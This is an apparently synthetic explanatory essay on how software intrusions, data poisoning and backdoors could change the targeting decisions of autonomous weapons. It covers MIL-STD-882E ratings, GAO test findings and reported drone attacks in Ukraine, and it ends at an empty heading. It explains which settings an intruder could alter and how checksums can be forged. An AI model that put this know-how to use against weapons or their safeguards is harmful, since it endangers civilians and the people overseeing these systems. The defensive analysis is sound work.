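# How Software Break-ins Could Alter the Decisions of Autonomous Weapons

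## How a learning weapon reaches a decision, and what software access changes

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Software selects the targets, and in newer weapons part of that software learned its behaviour from example data, whereas older weapons follow only rules that a programmer wrote. In 2017 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a short paper on what this reliance on software means for security. In it, Vignard described any cyber vulnerability in such a system as a "gateway to a much more powerful level of processing and potential decision making", and added that managing cyber faults has higher stakes once a system is autonomous.

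A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or procedure that an attacker can use. If the attack succeeds, the weapon is compromised, meaning that the attacker can read or change part of its software or data. An attacker who compromises the video software of a remotely piloted drone can show the pilot a false picture, but the pilot still has to believe it and give the command to fire. On an autonomous drone, the picture goes straight to the software that picks the target, so the same compromise can affect the use of force more directly.

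Taken literally, "any" is too strong. A flaw in the software that reads the battery gauge leads to the targeting software only if some path connects the two, and engineers can cut such paths. Vignard was writing for diplomats at the start of formal talks on autonomous weapons, and based the gateway claim on general reasoning, not on an experiment with a weapon. It is more useful to ask, for each design, how far an attacker could get from a given flaw towards the decision.

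The second half of the claim concerns fault management, which means preventing, detecting, containing and recovering from faults before they cause harm. People have traditionally done much of this just by being present. Vignard worried that autonomy removes them, either because events move too fast or because nobody can tell what the software is doing. Operators who have lost contact with a weapon cannot know whether it still works properly. The longer a weapon stays out, the longer an enemy has to find its flaws, and its owners may be unable to repair it remotely or recall it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years. Learned software also sometimes does surprising things that turn out to be right, and operators who get used to this can no longer rely on surprising behaviour as a warning sign.

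Some people think, however, that more autonomy makes an arsenal more resilient, because an enemy cannot jam a radio link that a weapon does not need. Vignard mentions this argument only in a footnote. Doing without the link also closes one way in for an attacker, but it takes away the operator's means of stopping the weapon if its attack starts to go wrong.

### Who selects the target

American policy separates weapons by who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage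 only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find potential targets, track and rank them, time the shot and steer the missile.

The department defines "specific groups" quite narrowly. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a type of tank does not. So when an operator sends a weapon into a valley to attack any tanks of a certain model it finds there, the operator has chosen a category and an area, and the weapon selects the target.

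Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends as much on its owners' intentions and procedures as on its software. A "fire and forget" homing missile qualifies if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. The missile itself might home on anything similar. The label therefore describes how the owners intend to use the weapon and does not guarantee what it will do after a compromise. If an intruder replaces the stored target of a semi-autonomous weapon, the weapon will attack something that no operator chose. Supervision is no guarantee either, because the operator's screen and the stop command both rely on software that an intruder could alter.

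Other governments define autonomy differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collected several definitions, including a British one that reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent and direction. Hardly any weapon would meet that standard. The American definition is more useful for security work because it depends on what the weapon can do without an operator, which an investigator can check.

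### From camera frame to attack

Boulanin and Verbruggen reduce every autonomous machine to three capabilities: sensing, deciding and acting. The International Committee of the Red Cross divides the same sequence into detecting, identifying, tracking and attacking a target. A "decision" here is just the output of a calculation. For example, an operator might send a drone to a stretch of road to find and attack tanks.

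The drone's camera produces frames, which are grids of numbers representing brightness and colour. Other sensors supply position, speed and direction. Ordinary programmed code collects all this data, timestamps it and resizes the frames for the next step.

The drone then uses learned software for detection, which means marking any part of the frame that may hold an object of interest. The part of the software whose behaviour comes from data is called a model, and it is stored in the drone's memory as a long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training. In supervised learning, a common method for images, they run the model on pictures that people have already labelled, compare its answers with the labels, and adjust the weights slightly to bring the next answers closer. They repeat this many times. In deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in image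 recognition, the model builds complicated features out of simpler ones, such as corners and contours, without anyone writing rules about turrets or tracks.

Boulanin and Verbruggen liken such a model to a black box because engineers can observe its inputs and outputs but struggle to follow how it gets from one to the other. Tampering can be harder to spot in a model's weights than in code a programmer can read, because a changed weight is one number among millions. Comparing the whole file with an approved copy will still expose a change, provided that the developers froze the model when training ended. Some models keep learning in use, so they have no single approved version to compare with. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that these models might also learn something nobody intended.

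The drone then has to label what it has found. A classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "tank" or "bus", together with a confidence score. (Many systems detect and classify in one pass, with a single model.) A typical classifier first computes a raw score for each label it knows and then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

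If the raw scores are 3 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", the confidences come out at about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The formula only compares the labels on the list with one another, so the 67 per cent need not be the chance that the object is a tank. Even a combine harvester must get one of the three labels unless the developers have provided for "none of these". Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that meant nothing to a human viewer but that a model labelled as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence.

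Tracking links the boxes in successive frames, so that the software treats them as one moving object and can predict where it will be next. Programmers usually write the tracking code by hand, using geometry and statistics, although some trackers also contain learned parts.

Target selection usually follows programmed rules, which can be simple. They may check whether the label is on the permitted list, whether the confidence has stayed above a set threshold for long enough, whether the object is inside the permitted area, and whether the mission time has run out. If several objects pass, another rule ranks them. More elaborate control software compares possible actions by scoring how well each would serve the goal. Boulanin and Verbruggen argue that a control system does only what its programming makes it do, however complex that programming is.

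Engagement comes last. Guidance software steers the drone towards the object and other software arms and fires the warhead, again by programmed rules.

If the threshold is 80 per cent, the object on the road, which scores 67, falls short and the drone goes on searching. An intruder who can write to the drone's memory could turn that outcome into an attack in several ways. Changing the weights so that the object scores higher takes some knowledge of machine learning. Lowering the threshold to 60, adding "truck" to the permitted list, or redrawing the permitted area around a different road takes none. Protecting the model but not the small settings files around it therefore protects only part of the decision. A design that keeps those settings where an intruder in the camera software cannot write to them closes off part of Vignard's gateway, even if it has other flaws.

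### Three routes to a wrong decision

Vignard grouped spoofed sensors, corrupted data streams and doctored training sets as cyber methods of subverting an autonomous weapon. These attacks call for different defences, so it helps to separate them by where the attacker gets in.

Outside deception means misleading the weapon through its physical surroundings or radio signals, without entering its software. Examples include a painted dummy tank and a false satellite-navigation signal. The software still runs as its developers delivered it, but it reaches a wrong answer because its sensors pick up misleading information.

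After a weapon is delivered, an attacker can compromise its deployed software by breaking into the weapon itself or into a system that loads data onto it. The attacker can then change a map, a threshold, one of the model's weights, or a camera frame on its way to the model. The sensors may still be recording the scene correctly.

An attacker can corrupt a weapon before delivery, while developers are still building it. One way is to poison the training data, which means corrupting the examples that a model learns from. This can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model performs normally in tests without it. Programmers can also hide backdoors in ordinary code. Vignard pointed to commercial components as a particular concern, because armed forces now take much of their technology from civilian companies that did not design it to military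 security standards, and then try to add security afterwards.

The effect of an attack on a weapon does not show how the attacker caused it. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Vignard's example is a stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistakes for a speed-limit sign. An attacker might cause this same mistake either by altering the sign itself, which is outside deception, or by altering the image inside the car, which is a compromise.

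A defender's checks, though, will give different results depending on the kind of attack. Comparing the software on the weapon with an approved copy should expose a compromise of the deployed software, as long as the intruder does not also control the comparison. It will not detect outside deception, because the software has not changed. Nor will it detect corruption introduced before delivery, because the approved copy contains the same corruption, as does every other weapon that received that software. The Department of Defense counts decoys, jamming, cyberattack and infiltration of the supply chain alike as causes of failure. This makes sense for a commander who cares only whether the weapon works, but someone who has to repair it needs to know which of them happened. Strictly speaking, Vignard's gateway covers only cases in which the attacker reaches the software, before or after delivery.

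### Two reported attacks

In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that machine learning in weapons was still at the stage of experimental research, and they thought it unlikely to be used in deployed weapons soon. Most weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves at the time were defensive, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision. Two attacks that became public in 2026 show how much has changed since then.

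The earlier of them took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) credits the story to Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist, whose report is based on an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones to the front with an autonomous mode deliberately switched on. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck.

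This account comes entirely from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako noted that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. Nobody has published what the model could recognise or what rules governed target selection. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that there were few rules, and that the choice of area mostly took the place of the list of permitted targets that other systems would use.

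There is more evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet Meduza, explains why Ukrainian officials and experts think the drones in this and similar attacks worked without an operator. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside recovered drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer, images of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports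 that Nvidia looked at photographs of the hardware and confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robotics and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars.

The investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, was meant to choose the exact target. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is a borderline case of an autonomous weapon. Propane tanks in general are a category, and a weapon is autonomous if its software chooses among them. A lawyer could reply that the tanks at one station are a discrete group, which the operator selected by choosing the station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) takes the first view in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

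The evidence comes from one side in a war. The wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones, so the account of the fatal one is partly inferred from them. The evidence is still much stronger than a manufacturer's claim, because the hardware exists and its maker has identified it.

Neither attack involved hacking. At Bakhmut, according to Kokhanovskyy, the drones did what their users had set them to do. The Insider reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there, before reaching the tanks. On that account, a navigation failure caused the deaths, not an intruder or a mistaken label. An intruder could have caused the same outcome by altering the drone's map, and people on the street could not have told the difference. Mako points out that weapons without a data link may leave behind no operator's log or video. The available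 information about the software at Zaporizhzhia comes from computers that investigators recovered from the wreckage.

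## Defining failure and rating how much harm the software can do

Nobody can judge whether a weapon is secure without first writing down what it must not do. Developers must then decide how thoroughly to check each piece of software that could make it do those things. In the United States, they start from two definitions in Directive 3000.09.

### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Causes include enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, coding errors, operator mistakes, spoofing (feeding a sensor or receiver false signals) and unforeseen situations. Because the definition includes perceived failures, it covers cases where a crew switches off a working weapon because it mistakenly believes intruders control it.

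An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes hitting the intended target but doing more harm to bystanders than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An intruder can also cause a failure without an unintended engagement, for instance by making a drone ignore every tank it passes.

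For the department, minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This rules out a weapon that never fires, which would prevent all unintended engagements, because it could not meet those objectives. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable". Instead, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

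The second definition depends on what people intended, which makes it hard to apply when an intruder has deceived them. Suppose altered software labels a bus as a tank and the operator approves the attack. The operator intended to hit that object but thought it was a tank. A reviewer should probably treat this as an unintended engagement, since the operator did not mean to attack a bus, but the definition's wording does not make this clear.

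The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives developers a more concrete list of things to prevent. Its examples include accidental firing, firing on unintended targets and collisions, and its concerns include a machine taking orders from enemy operators. What counts as safe also changes during a mission. An armed weapon is unsafe while a crew is transporting it but safe, "except to the enemy", when it engages a target. Developers therefore need a separate list for each phase of use.

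### How the standard rates software

The American armed forces rate dangers like these with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of the possible accident, or "mishap", with its probability. Severity has four levels. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps involve lesser injuries and losses.

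Engineers can often estimate probability for hardware from how often similar parts have broken. Software does not wear out, and the record of one program says little about another written for a different job. For software the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that a function has over dangerous hardware, in five categories:

1. Autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene in time to prevent a mishap.
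2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls the hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. This category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system must complete the software's command, or the software supplies safety-critical information for a critical decision. Either way, several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
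4. Influential: the software supplies safety-related information that helps an operator decide, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact: the software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies or carries information that matters for safety.

The names are confusing because Directive 3000.09 uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" to describe whole weapons, but here they describe individual software functions, so one autonomous weapon could contain functions in all five categories.

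Severity and control together give each function a criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A lower index requires more safety work, and index 5 requires none. At index 4, developers only have to run tests aimed at safety. At index 3, they must test in depth and analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

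The index shows how much checking a function needs, not how likely it is to fail. If developers leave the work for index 1 unfinished, they must record a high risk. The programme's manager then either pays for the work or asks a more senior authority to accept the risk formally. If that authority accepts it, the software can enter service without the full checks.

These ratings come from the 2012 text. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same edition with amendments called Change 1. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024), Pentagon engineers DeLuca and Vega describe additions that concern civilian harm rather than the software matrix. Developers must now identify requirements for limiting civilian harm and pass them to their suppliers. The 2012 text already required analysts to consider effects on the public, so the change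 mostly makes an existing duty harder to overlook.

A larger revision of the standard may follow. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that there would be an edition F if the department chose to keep and revise it. A safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still cites edition E.

### One classifier, two ratings

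The drone in the earlier example has a classifier that labels objects "tank", "truck" or "bus". Suppose first that the classifier only advises an operator, who watches the road through a separate camera and must approve each attack. A separate program also checks the target's position against a map of forbidden areas.

The worst plausible result of a wrong label is that the drone attacks a bus and kills the passengers, which is catastrophic. Target recognition on any lethal weapon falls into this column because one possible death is enough, and there is no higher level for a hundred deaths. The rating can therefore change only with the control category.

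The classifier belongs in category 3, with an index of 2, because a label that could get people killed is safety-critical. Category 4, which would give an index of 3, sounds right for advice but covers only safety-related information, and the standard uses that term for marginal and negligible harm. The standard isn't quite consistent, because by these definitions the cell for category 4 and catastrophic harm should be empty, yet it contains an index of 3. A reviewer should check the choice of category first, since a developer short of time has an obvious reason to prefer the milder one.

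Now suppose that the drone selects targets by itself. The classifier has the same weights and makes the same mistakes, but nobody has to approve the result. It moves to category 1 and an index of 1. Two intermediate designs are also worth rating:

| Role of the classifier | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Advises an operator who has independent means of checking the target | 3 | 2 |
| Advises an operator who sees only what the software displays | 2 (closest fit) | 1 |
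| Selects targets, but an independent monitor or supervising operator has time to intervene | 2 | 1 |
| Selects targets, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 |

When people could die, neither adding a monitor nor having an operator with no independent view of the target reduces the required work, although a monitor may well make the weapon safer. The standard also counts data as software, so the files that hold the confidence threshold and the list of permitted targets need the same scrutiny as the program that reads them.

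Index 1 adds code analysis to what index 2 requires, but code analysis is poorly suited to a model whose behaviour lies in millions of weights. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) considers this problem for the Navy office that certifies weapons as safe under MIL-STD-882E. It calls a code check of machine-learning functions impractical and proposes involving a person instead, which would lower the function's rating so that the check is no longer necessary.

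Nagy and Miller illustrate this on paper with a delivery robot. Its computer vision identifies the customer, and a user watching a screen can verify the person's identity, cancel the delivery or take manual control. They concede that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, and that evaluators may then have to accept the risk. This limitation applies to a weapon that has no link to its operator.

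Even where the check is feasible, the lower rating depends on the person's ability to notice a mistake. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that final approval is meaningless if users lack the knowledge to judge the algorithm's output. MIL-STD-882E ranks training and procedures last among ways to reduce risk, and developers should avoid relying on them alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. If one intruder can alter both the label and what the operator sees, the operator is not an independent safeguard, and the classifier should go back to index 1.

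### Faults that an attacker chooses

Nagy and Miller count 31 root causes of failure in machine-learning systems and at least 15 weapon functions that these could affect, which makes at least 465 combinations to assess. Their list includes hacking and false data alongside mislabelled training examples and overconfident operators. Listing them together makes sense for a checklist, because hitting a bus by mistake does the same harm whatever the cause, but it makes much less sense to estimate the likelihood of all these causes in the same way.

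In one example, a ship's crew downloads new training data for its weapons over a poor connection. The transfer breaks off several times, and a mix-up with the checksums leaves the crew believing it has a good copy. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and a mismatch reveals damage. With a typical 32-bit checksum, random damage goes unnoticed about once in four billion cases. But an intruder who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so the change goes unnoticed every time. To prevent this, the check has to depend on a secret key that the intruder lacks.

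The same problem affects any failure rate measured in ordinary use, which is an average:

failure rate = the sum, over all situations, of (how often the situation arises × the chance of failure in it)

A classifier might mistake a bus for a tank half the time in one unusual kind of glare and never otherwise. If that glare occurs on one mission in 10,000, the measured error rate is one in 20,000 missions. An intruder who can alter the camera frames can add the glare on every mission, raising the rate to one in two. This happens because the intruder has made the glare more common, although the classifier is no worse than before.

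Timing affects the risk in a similar way. If a drone spends one minute of a 100-minute flight above friendly troops, a randomly timed fault has a one per cent chance of occurring in that minute, but an attacker can wait until then to cause one.

Attackers can also invalidate calculations about backup systems. If two independent checks each miss one error in 2,000, both will miss one in four million. MIL-STD-882E generally treats a probability below one in a million as "improbable". A catastrophic hazard with that label counts as a medium risk, but at the next level up, "remote", it would be a serious one. If one flaw gives an intruder access to both checks, engineers have no grounds for multiplying the two figures.

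Measured rates are still useful for predicting accidents, and attackers may fail to get in or lack the knowledge to find the rare situation. But their chance of success depends on their skill and on how they respond to the defences, and test flights measure neither. The software index remains more useful when attacks are possible because it doesn't include a probability. It depends on how bad the result could be and on who or what could prevent it.

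This rating method has a different weakness because it rates each function by its intended job. The software that reads a drone's battery gauge could easily end up in category 5, with no safety work required. If that software shares memory with the target list, an intruder may be able to use it to reach a function with an index of 1. The 2021 safety guide recommends separating safety-significant software from the rest, both physically and functionally. Unless developers have made and tested that separation, an index of 5 doesn't justify leaving a function out of a security review.

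### Faults peculiar to autonomous machines

An intruder may not need access to the targeting software's memory. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, argues that autonomous machines can fail in ways that other automation cannot, and that attackers might be able to cause these failures. An autonomous machine usually has to choose its next action from far more options than it can examine, so its designers give it shortcuts for rationing time, memory and information. Atkinson conjectures that these shortcuts are a main source of the failures.

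Some of the faults concern what he calls attention, or how the machine divides its limited computing power among tasks. Someone who can trigger new tasks can draw that power away from the important ones. Other faults arise when two goals conflict and the software relaxes the wrong one. Machines that learn or update a picture of the world can also keep relying on conclusions that newer information has overturned.

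Atkinson mentions energy management as a function that can generate its own goals, as when a robot vacuum cleaner stops work to recharge. If a drone had a similar function, an intruder who could only falsify the battery reading might send it home mid-mission. That would be a failure, though not an unintended engagement, and it would have come through the supposedly harmless battery software.

The argument is plausible, but Atkinson did not test it. He started from fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and an analogy with human mental disorders, and he did not settle which of the faults an attacker could induce. Most of his examples involve software that plans and weighs goals, so they apply less to a small drone that runs a classifier and a few fixed rules.

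Atkinson also criticises "ill-informed" attempts to constrain such machines from outside, arguing that their main strength is the ability to act in ways nobody anticipated. The Pentagon's safety guide instead recommends fixed checkpoints at which an operator, or simple software that engineers can verify, reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. The guide's position is easier to defend for weapons, since an action nobody anticipated may be an unintended engagement.

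### Where safety and security are still separate

The Department of Defense requires both safety and security work on these weapons, but under different rules. Directive 3000.09 instructs the armed services to follow MIL-STD-882E for software safety and DoD Instruction 8500.01 for cybersecurity. Nagy and Miller likewise list security and safety certification as separate steps for a Navy weapon.

The division partly reflects what safety engineers have traditionally worked on. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, without specifying whose intention matters. An analyst could read this as excluding sabotage, because the saboteur intends the harm. The directive's definition of failure rules out that reading, but a team that works mainly from the safety standard might not consider it.

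Some work addresses both safety and security. The 2021 guide advises programme offices to make sure that nobody can subvert an authorised person's command of an unmanned system, and to secure the connection between controller and vehicle. These are recommendations, but a programme that departs from them should document its reasons. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), a student team at the Naval Postgraduate School, used a risk framework written for the security and privacy of information systems to analyse safety hazards in AI aids for air and missile defence, such as faulty training data and operators who distrust the software.

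Safety and security measures can also conflict. The guide recommends an abort function that puts the machine into a safe state, but also that the machine obey only valid commands from whoever has authority over it. Very strict checks on the sender's identity could block a genuine abort order if a radio is damaged or a key is lost, while loose checks can let the enemy send the order and end the mission. MIL-STD-882E warns generally that a measure chosen to suit one discipline may create hazards in another, so specialists are supposed to coordinate. But if a safety team and a security team certify the same abort function separately, each could ask for a change that the other would reject.

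## Finding and closing the ways into the software

MIL-STD-882E sets out which functions developers should check most thoroughly, but an intruder may get in through software only distantly connected to them. A security review therefore needs a list of every route by which data can enter the weapon. The Pentagon's chief testing office regards any exchange of information as a potential access point, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Even a drone that never connects to the internet exchanges information with satellites, laptops and the factory that built it.

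### Listing the entry points

A reviewer would list at least seven kinds of entry point for the tank-hunting drone in the earlier example. The last column assumes that nothing inside the drone stops an intruder from moving from the entry point to other parts of the system.

| Entry point | What normally comes through it | What an intruder could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Operator's commands, video, stop orders | The radio software and every function that obeys commands |
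| Ground station | Mission plans, maps, lists of permitted targets | The operator's screen, and the settings of every weapon the station prepares |
| Maintenance equipment | Fault logs, diagnostic tests | Stored files, because technicians need deep access to do repairs |
| Update channel | New software and new model weights | Any part of the software, if the weapon accepts the file as genuine |
| Suppliers | Parts, code and training data | Whatever the supplier makes, in every copy |
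| Commercial computer | The operating system and drivers that came with it | Every program running on that computer |
| Machine-learning libraries | Code that loads and runs the model | The model's weights, inputs and outputs |

An intruder can use the data link only while the weapon is switched on and within radio range. The other routes are mostly open earlier, in a depot or factory, and several give access to many weapons at once.

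Machine-learning libraries matter because of their position. A library is ready-made code that developers borrow instead of writing their own, and the popular ones for running models are large, open-source and written mainly for civilian users. An intruder in the radio software still has to find a path to the classifier, but one who exploits a flaw in the library is already inside the program that produces the labels. (A supplier can also deliver a model that learned from poisoned data, which is a different problem from a flaw in the code around it.)

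Some entry points are easy to overlook, and GAO lists radar receivers, USB devices and compact discs among them. A weapon with no network connection of its own may also plug into an electrical system that has one. Programme offices did not always know which industrial controllers (the small computers that run things like engines and fire suppression) their weapons contained. Several officials thought their weapons were safer than other systems because the weapons had no direct connection to the internet.

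The reviewer then has to follow each route inwards, noting which data an intruder could change at each step and which program reads it next, until the path ends or reaches a function with a criticality index of 1. Such paths exist in ordinary machines. In 2015, researchers broke into a Jeep Cherokee remotely through an internet-connected component, then crossed the kind of gateway Vignard describes to reach the network linking the car's internal controllers. From there, they could shut off the engine and control the brakes.

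### What the Pentagon's own testers found

For the 2018 review, GAO read test reports on selected weapons from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials across the department, including staff from nine major programmes. It published no names, for secrecy. Nearly all the major programmes that were operationally tested in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten their missions.

The testers rarely needed advanced methods. In one case, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software with default passwords that nobody had changed, so testers looked them up. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. On another system, testers took over the operators' terminals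 and could watch and manipulate what the operators saw.

Operators often failed to notice testers breaking into their systems. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to put it out of action, its operators didn't suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but the operators ignored it because it was always red.

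Finding a flaw did not always lead to a repair. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from its previous assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities again to take control. Officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error.

These findings do not establish a failure rate for weapons in service, because the programmes were still in development and could fix flaws before fielding, and GAO did not choose its nine programme offices as a statistical sample. GAO also reported no results for learned targeting software, so its evidence is about access to weapons in general, not what an intruder could do to a classifier.

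The tests probably also missed many weaknesses. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers could not always attack the contractor's network, even when the weapon depended on it. They mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and generally did not test industrial controllers. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

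Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. Staff on one programme complained that the testers had more information and access than a real adversary would, and staff on another objected that testers had asked for design details. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers aren't bound by a test team's deadline or budget, and that giving testers extra information partly makes up for those limits by simulating a more capable enemy.

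The testers' assumption looks realistic for attack drones, because these weapons regularly come down in enemy territory, as the Russian wreckage in Ukraine showed. An enemy who recovers one can study it for months. The officials have a point about how quickly an outsider could break in.

Other officials were confident in their systems' security but had no test results to support this. They cited the security controls they had installed, such as restrictions on what each user could do. One system had those restrictions, but its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

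### Cybersecurity practice since 2018

GAO's review found that the Pentagon had issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides on the subject since 2014. GAO's later annual reports suggest that practice has not kept up with these policies. The department's guidance described four cybersecurity assessments for a major programme. In two, testers work with the programme to find flaws, and in the other two they act as the enemy. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that fewer major programmes than the previous year had completed three of the four assessments before the milestones they were meant to inform. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported a further decrease.

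Programmes on the "middle tier", a faster route meant to take no more than five years, did little better. In 2025, three of 12 had completed the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage, or planned to. In 2026, four of 19 had done so or planned to. The rate fell from 25% to 21%, but with so few programmes it is better described as low and roughly unchanged.

Cybersecurity flaws are cheaper to fix while the design can still change. Two bomber upgrade programmes covered in the 2026 assessment intend to run key cybersecurity tests only after production has started. GAO accepts that any testing is a positive step but warns that late tests leave less time and money for repairs before deployment.

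The 2026 assessment also covers "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every user and device that tries to connect, including those already inside its own network. More programmes reported applying the principle than in 2025, but most still had no strategy for it. One reason they gave was that their system had no network connection, and officials said something similar in 2018. The department had still not written zero-trust guidance specifically for weapons.

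Both annual reports measure whether and when programmes test, using mostly questionnaires that the programmes fill in themselves. They do not show whether the weapons have become harder to break into. The department issued a new manual on cyber testing in February 2026, too late to affect these figures.

### Recorded intrusions into military drones

The known cases are older and less dramatic than the test results might suggest. In 2009 it emerged that militants in Iraq had been using cheap commercial software to record video from American drones, which broadcast it unencrypted. They could watch the video but not control the aircraft. In 2011 malware infected computers at the Nevada base where crews flew armed drones. The Air Force described it as a common password stealer on a support network, separate from the flight controls, and more of a nuisance than a threat.

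Later in 2011, Iran displayed a captured American stealth drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that specialists had jammed its communications link and fed it false satellite-navigation signals until it landed in Iran, while American officials blamed a malfunction. If the Iranian account is true, the specialists deceived the drone with outside signals and did not break into its software.

No public case shows an intruder altering the learned decisions of a fielded weapon, but this is weak evidence that it cannot happen. Until recently, hardly any deployed weapons selected targets with learned software, so there was little to attack. Armed forces also have reason to keep such an incident secret. They might never find out about one if the weapon had no data link and destroyed itself on impact.

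### Weapons that need no control link

A remotely piloted drone has to receive commands throughout its flight. An enemy can jam those commands or try to replace them with its own, and a flaw in the radio software may let an intruder do more than interfere with commands. A drone that selects its own targets can do without the receiver, which leaves no control link to jam or hijack. According to the accounts from Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia, the drones there flew without a link to an operator. For a small drone on a short flight through heavy jamming, removing the link may well reduce exposure more than any other single measure.

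How much cutting the link helps depends on the routes that remain. A drone without a link still receives its map and target list from a ground station, its software from an update file, and its computer from a supplier. Many such drones also use satellite navigation. The 2018 GAO review describes a weapon that satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could physically get near it, so cutting its link would not have helped.

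Attacking before launch is harder in some ways because the intruder cannot watch the mission and adjust. Every change has to work on its own, perhaps days later and in a place the intruder has to guess. But a ground station may prepare dozens of drones, and one altered file could go to all of them, with no way to recall the drones after launch.

The argument also applies only to weapons that operate without supervision. An operator-supervised weapon needs a receiver for stop orders, and attackers could try to exploit that receiver. Designers can reduce this risk by having it accept only a short, authenticated stop message. This takes far less code than handling video and steering commands, and engineers can check a small piece of code much more thoroughly.

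### Separating programs and proving the code

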